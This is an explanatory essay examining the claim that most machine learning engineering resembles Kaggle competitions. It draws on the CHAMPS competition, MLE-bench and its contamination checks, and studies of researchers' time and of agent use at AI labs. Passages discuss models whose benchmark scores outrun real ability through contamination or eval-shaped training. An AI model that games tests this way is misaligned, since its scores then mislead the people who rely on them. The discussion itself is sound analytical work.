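# The argument that most machine learning engineering already resembles Kaggle competitions

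## What is a Kaggle-style task, and what is the argument about it?

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In machine learning, programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Kaggle opened in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. A company or research group provides a prediction problem and data, users compete to build the model that predicts best, and the site ranks them by a single score.

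Developers also use old Kaggle competitions to test AI agents, and increasingly to train them. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the results and act on them over many steps. The developers hope to automate machine learning engineering, the practical work of preparing data and building, training, testing and debugging models.

Some people hold that most of what engineers in AI labs do already resembles a Kaggle competition, so an agent that gets better at competitions has also got better at the job. Others hold that research advances come from deciding what to work on and how to measure success, and that a competition's hosts make those decisions before anyone enters.

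### One competition, from description to final score

In 2019 CHAMPS, a group of researchers at Bristol, Cardiff, Leeds and Imperial College, ran a Kaggle competition about nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. Interpreting the results depends partly on "scalar couplings", which are magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. Chemists can calculate these accurately using quantum mechanics, but the hosts estimated on the competition page that this took days or weeks per molecule. They wanted a model that could predict the couplings quickly.

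*A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (Bratholm, Gerrard and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose hosts settled much of the task before anyone entered. Most earlier work had predicted properties of single atoms or whole molecules, and the hosts wanted to start people working on pairs of atoms. They knew of no suitable database of laboratory measurements, so they took a public collection of about 134,000 small molecules and computed the couplings between atoms themselves. Then they split the molecules at random, 65% for training and 35% for testing, and gave competitors the answers for the training part only. The other part is a held-out test set, which competitors cannot learn from and which is used only for scoring. Scoring on it reveals when a model has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones.

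They also had to choose a metric, the number that decides how good a result is. There were eight types of coupling, in very unequal quantities: 811,999 pairs of one type in the test data against 24,195 of another. With a plain average error the common types would have swamped the rare ones. The hosts used this instead:

score = (1/T) Σₜ log [ (1/nₜ) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ]

Here T is the number of types (eight), nₜ is the number of pairs of type t, yᵢ is the true coupling for pair i and ŷᵢ is the predicted one. The part in square brackets is the average size of the error for one type. A lower score is better. Because the logarithm is taken before averaging across types, a 10% cut in one type's error improves the score by the same amount whichever type it is.

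Competitors began at this point by training models on the molecules with known answers, then uploaded a file with one predicted number for each test pair. Kaggle scored each file on 29% of the test data and showed the result on a public leaderboard. Scores on the other 71% stayed private and determined the final ranking and the prizes, the largest of which was $12,500. Competitors did not know which molecules were in which part, so tuning a model to the leaderboard was not a safe way to win.

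Over thirteen weeks, 2,700 teams sent in 47,800 sets of predictions. The best accuracy improved about twelvefold in the first week and about fourfold over the next twelve weeks. The winning model was 6 to 16 times as accurate as the hosts' own earlier method. The top 37 places were identical on the public and private leaderboards, which the hosts attributed to a large dataset without noise.

### From competition to exercise

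Competitions are convenient for agents because they all have the same parts. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) lists these parts: a task description, datasets, a metric, a computer to work on and a submission format. In its worked example, the task is to tell whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, including rules that do not appear in the training data. An agent wrote a program that tested its model by leaving out one rule at a time, to imitate the unseen rules, then retrained it on all the data and wrote out its predictions. Choosing that test took some engineering judgement, but somebody else had set the problem.

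A Kaggle-style task supplies the problem, the data and the metric, and scores submissions automatically on hidden data. Old competitions need to be converted first, because Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition ends. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses a typical method, which is to divide the public data into new training and test sets, hide the new test answers, and write a local program that grades submissions. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a largely automatic pipeline for this conversion. It starts from a catalogue of 11,649 competition entries and by default keeps finished competitions with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 gigabytes of data. Agents then write the code that prepares the data and computes the score, and a validator returns any errors to them to fix.

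If the score also serves as a reward, the task becomes a training environment. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the task repeatedly, and training makes the behavior that led to higher scores more likely. Improvement on tasks unlike those in training is called transfer.

A baseline is a simple or standard solution against which engineers compare later ones. In a hyperparameter sweep, they repeat a training run with different settings, such as the learning rate (how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of examples), to find good values. In an ablation, they remove or change one component to learn what it contributes. A sweep looks much like a competition entry because it ends in a best score, but the likeness is less obvious for an ablation, which ends in an explanation.

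### MLE-bench and its claim about the job

The clearest source for the idea that machine learning engineering resembles Kaggle is MLE-bench, a benchmark (a standard test) that OpenAI published in October 2024. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) wrote that they picked its tasks to represent the most important "day-to-day skills that ML engineers use in frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models.

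The team began with 5,673 finished competitions. It excluded those organised by Kaggle's users, whose quality Kaggle checks less strictly, which left 586. The team screened these by hand and kept 75, each approved by at least two engineers from leading AI companies. Winning a medal had to require modern machine learning skill, and the competition's description had to be clear without the discussion forum. The metric had to be computable on a local machine, the training and test data had to come from the same distribution, and the answer had to fit in a single table. The team rated 22 of the 75 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. It rated 38, including the CHAMPS competition, as medium, at two to ten hours, and placed the other 15 above that.

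The claim about day-to-day skills rests on the judgement of the engineers who chose the tasks. The paper contains no count of how engineers in frontier labs spend their hours. The selection criteria also excluded anything with a vague description or an awkward form of answer, so the remaining tasks were bound to resemble the tidier part of the job. The claim could still be true, because engineers can use a set of skills every day without spending most of the day on them. Chan and colleagues claimed only daily use, but the case for training agents on such tasks needs a stronger claim.

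An agent earned a bronze, silver or gold medal, under Kaggle's rules, if its result would have placed high enough on the competition's original private leaderboard. The thresholds depend on the number of teams. In a competition the size of CHAMPS, bronze means the top 10% (roughly the first 270 places), silver the top 5%, and gold about the first fifteen places. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, and could check whether a submission was valid but not what it would score.

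The best agent of 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview model working inside AIDE, a program built for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution. It won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions, with rates of 34.3% on the low-complexity ones and 8.8% on the medium-complexity ones. Scores have risen a lot since then, but the 85.71% that *EurekAgent* (2026) reports covers only seven low-complexity competitions, so it can't be compared with a figure for all 75.

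Two older results still matter for the argument. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, won medals in 8.7% of attempts inside AIDE but in only 0.8% and 4.4% inside two general-purpose programs. Those two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept the model working for the full day. A good part of a competition score can therefore come from using a program that suits the format, even when the model's knowledge of machine learning is the same. The second result is that o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions when given eight attempts at each instead of one. In slides from 2025, Chan and colleagues defend counting this way because, where an automatic metric exists, one can run many attempts and keep the best. That is reasonable, but the advantage disappears where no such metric exists.

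Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected tasks with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented datasets, and clear metrics. They write that real AI research and development often begins without a clear problem statement, and that "figuring out the dataset and metrics" is part of the work. They ask for further tests closer to the workflow of researchers who train large language models. But they argue that the benchmark still covers core parts of the work, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly.

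### Had the agents seen the answers?

Kaggle's data and many winning solutions are public, so a language model may well have been trained on them. This could cause contamination, in which exposure to test material raises a benchmark score without an equal gain on new problems. Chan and colleagues checked for this in GPT-4o by measuring its familiarity with each competition. Because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data, they defined familiarity as the average probability GPT-4o assigned to each successive fragment of text in the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners explaining their methods. They found no correlation between familiarity and score.

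They also rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any other details a solver didn't need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. A separate program that compared the agents' code with public solutions found no plagiarism.

This is good evidence against crude memorisation but rather weak evidence about anything subtler. The standard errors on those two percentages were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the checks could have missed an inflation of a point or two. The rewritten descriptions also kept many recognisable details. The new CHAMPS description drops the passages about drug design and prize money but keeps the file names and column headings, including "scalar_coupling_constant". Both checks used GPT-4o, although o1-preview produced the headline result. Chan and colleagues concede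 that it is hard to detect when a model reuses a high-level strategy, and they give no guarantee for later models. In early experiments, they found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce rows from the dataset of a Kaggle competition about the Titanic.

*CoMind* (2025) notes that the hidden test sets in MLE-bench often come from Kaggle's public training data, so other models that an agent downloads and builds on could have trained on those examples. Its developers therefore also entered their agent in eight competitions that were still running, whose answers were not yet public.

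Practising a type of task is different from seeing its answers. *AceGRPO* (2026) trained an agent on 134 competition tasks, after removing the 68 that overlap with MLE-bench. An agent trained this way has practised competitions extensively, but not the ones in the test. The 2024 checks cannot show how much such practice helps outside competitions, which is what the argument is about.

### The argument in steps

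The defence of training agents on Kaggle-style tasks runs like this:

1. Routine work fills most of the job of a machine learning engineer or researcher.
2. Routine work has the form of a competition. Somebody has settled the problem, the data and the metric, and what remains is to get a better number on held-out data.
3. An agent that practises on many varied tasks of that form builds the skill that the job uses.
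4. So the gains from such training are real skill and not an inflated score.

A stronger version adds a claim about the whole field:

5. This same skill is also what moves machine learning forward.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. The version here is a reconstruction from claims that different people make for different purposes, and some of those people would reject the rest of the argument.

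The steps need different kinds of support. One could find out how much of the job is routine, and how much of that routine has the form of a competition, by watching people work. Whether practice builds the right skill (step 3) is a question about learning, which even a close resemblance between the exercise and the job can't settle. The choice in step 4 between real skill and an inflated score is also less clear-cut than it looks.

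That choice leaves out a middle case, in which an agent has seen none of the answers but has learned mainly how to do competitions. It could have learned to divide up the training data, blend several models into one (as all the prize winners in the CHAMPS competition did), and use the whole time allowance. Some of these skills are useful at work, but how far they apply beyond competitions is an open question.

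Step 5 does not follow from the other steps, because engineers could spend 90% of their time on routine work while every advance came from the remaining 10%.

The opposing view is about that tenth hour, and holds that advances depend mainly on problem framing and research taste. Problem framing means deciding what question to ask, what data bear on it and what would count as success. Research taste is the wider judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A Kaggle-style task gives an agent no practice in framing, because the host has already done it, and nobody can tell from a high score whether the agent could have done it. Someone who holds this view can still accept that routine work fills most of the day.

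The CHAMPS competition provides evidence for both sides. The hosts chose to ask about pairs of atoms, to compute the couplings, and to give eight unequal types equal weight, and no competitor could have ranked higher by making better choices. But some of the hosts had worked on such predictions for years, and the competitors matched their best published accuracy within three weeks.

### Who defends it and who rejects it

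The argument predates AI agents and began with ordinary engineering. In *Machine learning isn't Kaggle competitions*, Evans (2014), writing from a data team at a technology company, imagines a start-up that predicts flight delays. It first has to decide whether it is helping airlines, ticket buyers or passengers who fly tomorrow. Then it has to choose a metric. Squared error, the usual one, penalises a prediction that is 20 hours off far more than one that is 10 hours off, though both are about equally useless to a traveller. The start-up also has to decide what data to buy, and cleaning the data can take 80% of the time if they come from many sources outside its control. After the modelling, which Evans calls the fun Kaggle part, somebody still has to run the model on live data and notice when it goes wrong.

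This is one person's experience, from a product team and not a research lab. But it counts against the claim that routine work has the form of a competition (step 2), because cleaning data is very routine work and Kaggle has mostly done it before competitors start. Machine Learning Mastery soon published a reply with the opposite title, *Machine Learning is Kaggle Competitions*, which concedes the main point that competition work is only part of what a business needs.

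Some people who build agents defend step 2. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) write that machine learning engineering has "a clear objective", getting the best performance on a given task with a given verifier, a program that checks and scores the result. This is closer to a definition than a finding, and work with a given task and verifier already resembles a Kaggle competition. OpenRSI, an open research community, uses the same setup for much larger work. For its index, it turns real model-development projects into environments with fixed verifiers and scores agents against the human recipe they started from. One sample task, on the first stage of training a language model, takes 18,432 hours of processor time per run.

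*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) comes closest to a full defence of the claim that varied practice builds general skill (step 3). Erdil and colleagues write for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They accept that reinforcement learning now tends to produce models that are very good at the narrow tasks they trained on and generalise poorly beyond them. They think the problem is the data, and that richer and more diverse environments will fix it, much as larger and broader collections of text did for earlier language models. But their argument gives little support to training on Kaggle-style tasks alone, because Mechanize wants its environments to include long tasks that "lack clear criteria for success", which Erdil and colleagues admit are hard to grade automatically.

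Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, starts from much the same observation but draws the opposite lesson. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that developers "take inspiration from the evals" (the published tests) when they design training environments, and that this, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do so well on tests and less well at work. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. This is only an analogy, and it is about programming contests, but it directly contradicts steps 3 and 4. If the analogy holds, training models on more competitions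 would make them better at competitions but improve little else.

Patel's own objection, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), is about the effort of training models for individual tasks. A biologist told Patel that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel did not dispute that, but thought at the time that nobody could build a training loop for every such task, because every lab prepares its slides differently and every job contains a hundred of these small tasks, which change from day to day. On this account, work can have exactly the form of a competition and still be a bad candidate for this kind of training.

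Some people doubt that better environments will bring the sudden jump in ability that others hope for, as the title of a 2025 forum post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, shows.

People in this debate tend to assume step 1, that routine work fills most of the job, and no one clearly argues for it. Chan and colleagues make a claim similar to step 4 in the MLE-bench paper, where they say they believe that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. They were testing general-purpose models, though. If a developer has trained an agent on a hundred or more tasks of the same form, a high score is weaker evidence of broader ability.

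The best-known forerunner of the claim that competition skill moves the field forward is the statistician David Donoho. *Getting Better at Machine Learning* quotes his essay "50 Years of Data Science", which calls the combination of predictive modelling and the "common task framework" the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In this framework, which Kaggle follows, many teams compete using shared data and a shared metric. But Donoho was praising the whole arrangement, including whoever sets the task, so one can agree that shared tasks have driven the field and still think that the scarce skill lies in setting them.

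## What do machine learning engineers and researchers spend their time on?

AI researchers have told interviewers that they spend most of their working time writing and fixing code. The evidence is rather thin, though, and comes from small sets of interviews, surveys of people in related jobs, and figures that AI companies have started to publish about their own agents.

These sources also measure different things. "Most of the work" can mean most of the hours, most of the tasks on a list, most of the tokens (fragments of text) that agents produce, or most of what makes the result good. The answer can differ between these measures, even for the same project.

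### Eight researchers describe their work

In *Automation of AI R&D*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Owen found them through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. All had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. Three worked or had recently worked in large industrial AI labs, two worked on open-source projects, one was at a start-up and two were graduate students. Only four had experience developing large language models, and one of those evaluated models after training. Eight people chosen this way can describe what the work involves, but their answers can't be used to estimate what percentage of its time the profession spends on each task.

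Owen's participants described a loop of four activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing experiments is mostly programming, which Owen divides into prototype engineering (getting a first version to work), performance engineering (making an existing system faster or measurably better in some other way) and debugging. Running experiments includes allocating computers and watching for failures. Seven participants also mentioned studying other people's work, and six stressed communication, mostly informal talk within a project.

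Six of the eight stressed that planning and hypothesis creation are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Owen concludes that hypothesis creation is "vital but quick", but says its duration is hard to specify because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. When researchers find a bug or an odd result, they also go through a smaller version of the loop, forming hypotheses about the cause and devising experiments to test them, so some of the time counted as debugging involves the same kind of reasoning as hypothesis creation.

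Owen's participants gave few numerical estimates. Asked how much time they would save if an agent could implement and run well-defined experiments by itself, one answered 60%. This person had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which needs less computation than the standard mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Another expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five participants were broadly closer to the first answer and three to the second. One participant guessed that debugging was about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work. Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests that a later study should record researchers' screens.

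It is also unclear how the balance changes over a career. According to the full report, the more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved towards managing others. The shorter version, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), states that engineering remained a core part of the work in all cases, even for senior people. Only two participants described their jobs as mainly management, so there is little evidence for either statement.

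Participants in Owen's interviews said how well two sample tasks represented their work. One was to add sparse attention to a supplied model, train it further and measure the result. The other was to find an error in code that runs several operations at once on a graphics processor. Owen chose these tasks because many existing tests use problems such as Kaggle competitions, which are "further removed from the real work of AI researchers". MLE-bench, which appeared two months later, made nearly the opposite claim. But Owen's remark is a reason for choosing the tasks, not a finding from the interviews, so the disagreement is between Owen's informed judgement and that of the engineers who picked the MLE-bench competitions.

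A smaller set of interviews suggests that how people divide their time depends on the size of their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom the interviewers knew through professional networks. The interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, while computing time for experiments is the main constraint on overall progress. Similarly, Owen's participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate job, but those involved in large ones found it a significant challenge. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and consulted the scheduling software's documentation to submit them.

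Forethought also reports that bugs, broadly defined, can include being confused about a question, coding an experiment to answer it, and realising only from the results that the question was misguided. One researcher thought that avoiding all such mistakes would make work significantly more efficient. They also make any count of hours harder to interpret, because a timesheet would record the time as engineering although the mistake was in framing the problem.

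### Is the time-consuming part routine?

Step 1 of the argument is that *routine* work fills most of the job, but the interviews support the slightly different claim that engineering does. Some engineering is routine, such as what one of Owen's participants called "babysitting training runs". But the same person described working out the hidden design of a chip to write faster code for it. Another participant said that the hardest faults are those where the program reports no error and the results are wrong. This participant also doubted that handing over implementation would help much with really new work, because writing the code yourself is how you learn the decisions in it, which you need to remember when something breaks.

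Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The tasks agents do well are not quite the same as those people find routine, but a gap this wide is another reason not to treat "engineering" as one kind of work.

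*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, draws a similar distinction. Nine core contributors rated how independently AI could do eleven types of development work, on a scale of one to five. They placed experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering. At that level, the AI works independently towards an objective that people have set. They placed designing model architectures and designing learning algorithms at level 2, and the other seven types at level 3. If level 4 is a fair sign that work is routine, two of the eleven types are routine. The ratings don't measure time, so those two types could still take up most of a team's week.

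So step 1 looks right if "routine" means engineering as opposed to planning. If "routine" means work that needs little judgement, the interviews don't show whether step 1 is right.

### Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?

People outside the labs often say that data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data. Evans cited this figure in 2014. That same year, Steve Lohr drew on interviews and expert estimates to report in the *New York Times* that data scientists spent 50% to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data.

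The survey that people usually cite came two years later, when CrowdFlower, a company that sold data-labelling and data-cleaning services, questioned about 80 data scientists for its 2016 *Data Science Report*. The report gave figures of 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it, and press coverage added the two together to get roughly 80% of working time. But these were the percentages of respondents who said they spent the *most* time on each activity. Someone who spent 35% of the week on cleaning, and less than that on anything else, would be among the 60%. The survey therefore can't show that cleaning takes 80% of anyone's time, and CrowdFlower had an interest in the problem looking large.

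Anaconda, which distributes data science software, used a better question in its 2020 *State of Data Science* survey of more than 2,000 people, asking respondents how they divided their time. On average, they reported spending 45% of it loading and cleaning data and 23% choosing, training and scoring models. These figures are estimates from memory. Data preparation is still the largest item, at a little over half the popular figure.

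Neither survey is a good guide to how people at a frontier lab spend their time. Many data scientists work with a business's own records, such as sales tables and customer databases, and clean them for one analysis at a time. A lab that trains language models works with huge collections of text and code, and its staff write programs to filter them, which a survey might well count as software engineering. Both surveys also predate today's coding agents. Research on large models still involves data work, though. One of Owen's participants pointed out that none of the sample tasks covered creating and curating datasets, although this takes significant research effort.

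### Engineers who keep models running

Many machine learning engineers are responsible for models that customers already use. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 of them in fields including chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. The engineers described a cycle of preparing data, experimenting, evaluating and gradually releasing new versions, and monitoring them for problems. They retrained models on fresh data, kept old versions as fallbacks, and in some organisations took turns being on call.

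The study doesn't break down hours, so it doesn't show which part of the cycle takes the most time. It does show that a sizeable part of the job begins once a model is good enough to release, which is about where a competition ends. Much of this work is routine, because it recurs every week and somebody has to do it, but that doesn't establish whether it has the form of a competition.

### Counting tasks

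Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes a different approach and lists what the job involves, grouping over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases. Three Epoch researchers compiled the list because O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations, covers the work too broadly. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

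They based the list on existing literature and brainstorming, and asked AI researchers to correct it. It appeared in a newsletter that, as Epoch AI notes, gives its authors' views and not those of the whole organisation. The work that Owen's participants described fits fairly well under the same six headings:

| Phase | What it covers | An example from Owen's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Finding a topic important enough to be worth a project |
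| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning an experiment whose two possible outcomes would separate two hypotheses |
| Build | Code and datasets | Implementing variants of sparse attention |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launching many experiments and making sure that faults in the computers don't kill them |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Reading a model's wrong answers and finding that most have the same cause |
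| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Answering questions that are holding up a colleague's project |

Each phase has subdivisions. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy and well used, and keeping the service to users stable. Monitoring means watching training and test runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting runs back on course.

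The three researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient, such as for looking something up or polishing a write-up. At 2 it "assists", speeding up parts of a task while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective.

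A list like this is useful for finding work that a benchmark leaves out. But counting its entries is a poor way to decide what "most of the work" is, because the count depends on how finely the job is divided. The compilers split a task whenever its parts could be automated at very different times. They also tried to divide tasks more finely where they require some taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training. Quick decisions may therefore make up a larger share of the list than of the working week.

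The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's estimate that AI "collaborates" or does more in over 90% of its AI research and development, and also reports that the share AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The levels match Epoch's, but 26% of the work could mean 26% of tasks, of hours or of code, and these could be very different amounts.

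### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the tokens of coding agents in the company's research organisation into the categories of Epoch's list. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

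This looks like strong support for step 1, since the records come from inside a frontier lab and code dominated them at the start of the year, but they show only the work that people delegate to agents. If a researcher decides to drop a project without consulting an agent, that decision produces no tokens. Planning may have a small share because it is quick or because people do it themselves. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the second reason is at least part of the explanation.

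A token also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of human time. An agent that watches a training run overnight may use many tokens on something a person would have done with an occasional glance, or not done at all. Agents can work in parallel, too. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour, and Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. Heavy users count for more in the token totals. The median researcher used over $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the mix of tokens reflects a mix of jobs.

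Agents also change how engineers divide their time. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week on code and 10 on planning and analysis, so code is 75% of the job. If agents cut the coding to 10 hours and everything else stays the same, code falls to half of the engineer's remaining hours, even though nearly all the agents' tokens may be code. OpenAI expects a similar shift, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort. Owen's interviews date from 2024, before most of this happened. It is quite possible that engineering filled most of a researcher's week then and fills less of it now because of agents.

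Other evidence from OpenAI is a better guide to human time than the token counts. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This suggests that agents have taken over some troubleshooting that colleagues used to do. The agents still needed supervision, however. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's agents also depend on people. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that sessions with its model Claude are "around 80% idly waiting for human input".

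### How much each part contributes

Hours, tasks and tokens measure effort, while people who stress research taste are usually thinking about results. One of Owen's participants said that the choice of topic has such high leverage because a project on an unimportant question stays unimportant however well the rest goes. Another warned that automation could have a much larger or smaller effect than one would expect from an estimate of work hours. In the Forethought interviews, one researcher similarly thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others.

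Contributions to a research project often multiply rather than add, so it can be misleading to say that a tenth of the time produces nine tenths of the value. If a project's value is the importance of its question times the quality of its execution, doubling either one doubles the value and a zero in either leaves nothing, so neither factor can be credited with a separate share. OpenAI describes its own research in much this way, saying that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together and that a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest. A lab can still ask which factor it is short of, but it can't find out from a record of how its staff spend their hours.

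## Which parts of the work have the form of a competition?

Of the routine jobs in machine learning engineering, building baselines and running hyperparameter sweeps are the most like a Kaggle competition. Data cleaning, ablations, debugging and monitoring are less like one, although engineers usually do them ultimately to improve some score. Whether step 2 of the argument holds therefore depends largely on whether work done to improve a score counts as having the form of a competition.

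Five questions help to tell how close a piece of work comes:

1. Has somebody already settled the problem?
2. Are the data ready to use?
3. Does a metric already exist?
4. Is scoring quick and cheap?
5. Does only the score matter?

In the CHAMPS competition, the answer to all five questions was yes by the time it opened. For most work in a lab, the answers are mixed. The table gives rough judgements for a lab that trains language models, though individual projects could differ.

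| Work | Problem settled | Data ready | Metric exists | Scoring quick and cheap | Only the score matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Partly | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Sweeps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on model size | Sometimes |
| Ablations | Partly | Yes | Not for the conclusion | Depends on model size | No |
| Debugging | No | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
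| Run monitoring | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |

### Baselines and sweeps

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained the language model SmolLM3. It advises teams to start with a design that others have already proven. The Qwen models, for instance, started from Llama's design, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. Building a known design and measuring it is much like making a first competition entry, except that the engineer needs a fair point of comparison rather than the highest score, because a badly tuned baseline makes every later idea look better than it is.

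In a hyperparameter sweep, the model, the data and the measure of error are already fixed, and a program can try many learning rates and keep the best. But the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a guide by Google researchers, advises engineers to spend comparatively little time simply pushing the error down. Its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* says that the main aim of an experiment is usually to understand the problem better.

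Their method gives each hyperparameter a role in the experiment. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model with more layers makes fewer errors. The number of layers is the "scientific" hyperparameter, because the experiment measures its effect. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter. Its best value generally depends on the model's design, so the engineer has to tune it separately for each number of layers to make the comparison fair. Other settings can stay "fixed", but the conclusion might not hold if they change.

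Each sweep over learning rates in this experiment is a small competition that the best score wins, but the experiment as a whole is not a competition, because it is meant to answer a question about layers. According to Google, the best learning rate is rarely worth knowing for its own sake, since the next change to the system may alter it.

A defender of step 2 could fairly reply that Google's guide recommends insight because it leads to better performance in the end, and that someone trying to win a competition needs insight for the same reason.

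### Ablations end in a belief

An engineer running an ablation uses a metric but doesn't try to maximise it. Suppose a text filter combines three rules, and a small model trained on the filtered text answers 54% of test questions correctly. The engineer removes one rule, repeats the training, and gets 51%, so she concludes that the rule contributes 3 points. The ablation is successful if that conclusion is true, regardless of the size of the drop.

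In this case it might not be. If the engineer tuned the filter's cut-off only for the version with three rules, retuning it for two might bring the score back up to 53%. The rule would then contribute only 1 point, but nobody could tell this from the first pair of numbers. To reward an agent for good ablations, a developer would have to score the belief itself, perhaps by checking its predictions against experiments the agent hasn't seen, which somebody would first have to run.

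Choosing what to test also matters. Hugging Face warns that perfect ablations of irrelevant choices waste as much computing as sloppy ablations of important ones. An agent gets no practice in choosing what to test if the task specifies which component to remove.

Hugging Face also uses "ablation" for testing a proposed change against the current baseline, which is closer to a competition. It advises adopting a change if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as lower memory use, without harming performance too much. That decision depends mostly on scores, though someone still has to judge how much loss of performance is acceptable.

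These scores are also only proxies for the full model's scores. Training the full model for every test would take too much compute, so teams use smaller or shorter runs. Hugging Face found that promising results at small scale sometimes failed to carry over to the large model. In a competition, the score on the hidden data is the final result and doesn't need to carry over to a larger model.

### What counts as dirty data?

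Some data cleaning has right answers. In Evans's flight example, the same airport appears under different names and the dates come in odd formats. An engineer could write a program to check each repair. A lab that collects text from the web also has to decide what counts as dirty data. Whether a filter should remove advertisements or badly written forum posts depends on what the model is for.

A sensible judgement about the quality of training text can still be wrong. Hugging Face gives the example of a large archive of scientific papers, which can make models worse, especially small ones, even though it seems like excellent training text. It attributes this to the papers being highly specialised and sharing a narrow academic style, while models learn best from varied, general text. An engineer may therefore have to train a model on a collection and score the result to find out whether the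 collection should be included.

A lab could turn data curation into a competition by fixing the model and the training procedure, letting an agent change only the data, and scoring the trained model. The fixed model would have to be small to limit the compute needed for scoring, and text that harms a small model may be useful to a large one. The competition might therefore reward the wrong choices for large models. This matters because data curation is, according to Hugging Face, "by far the most influential aspect" of training language models.

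### Debugging and monitoring

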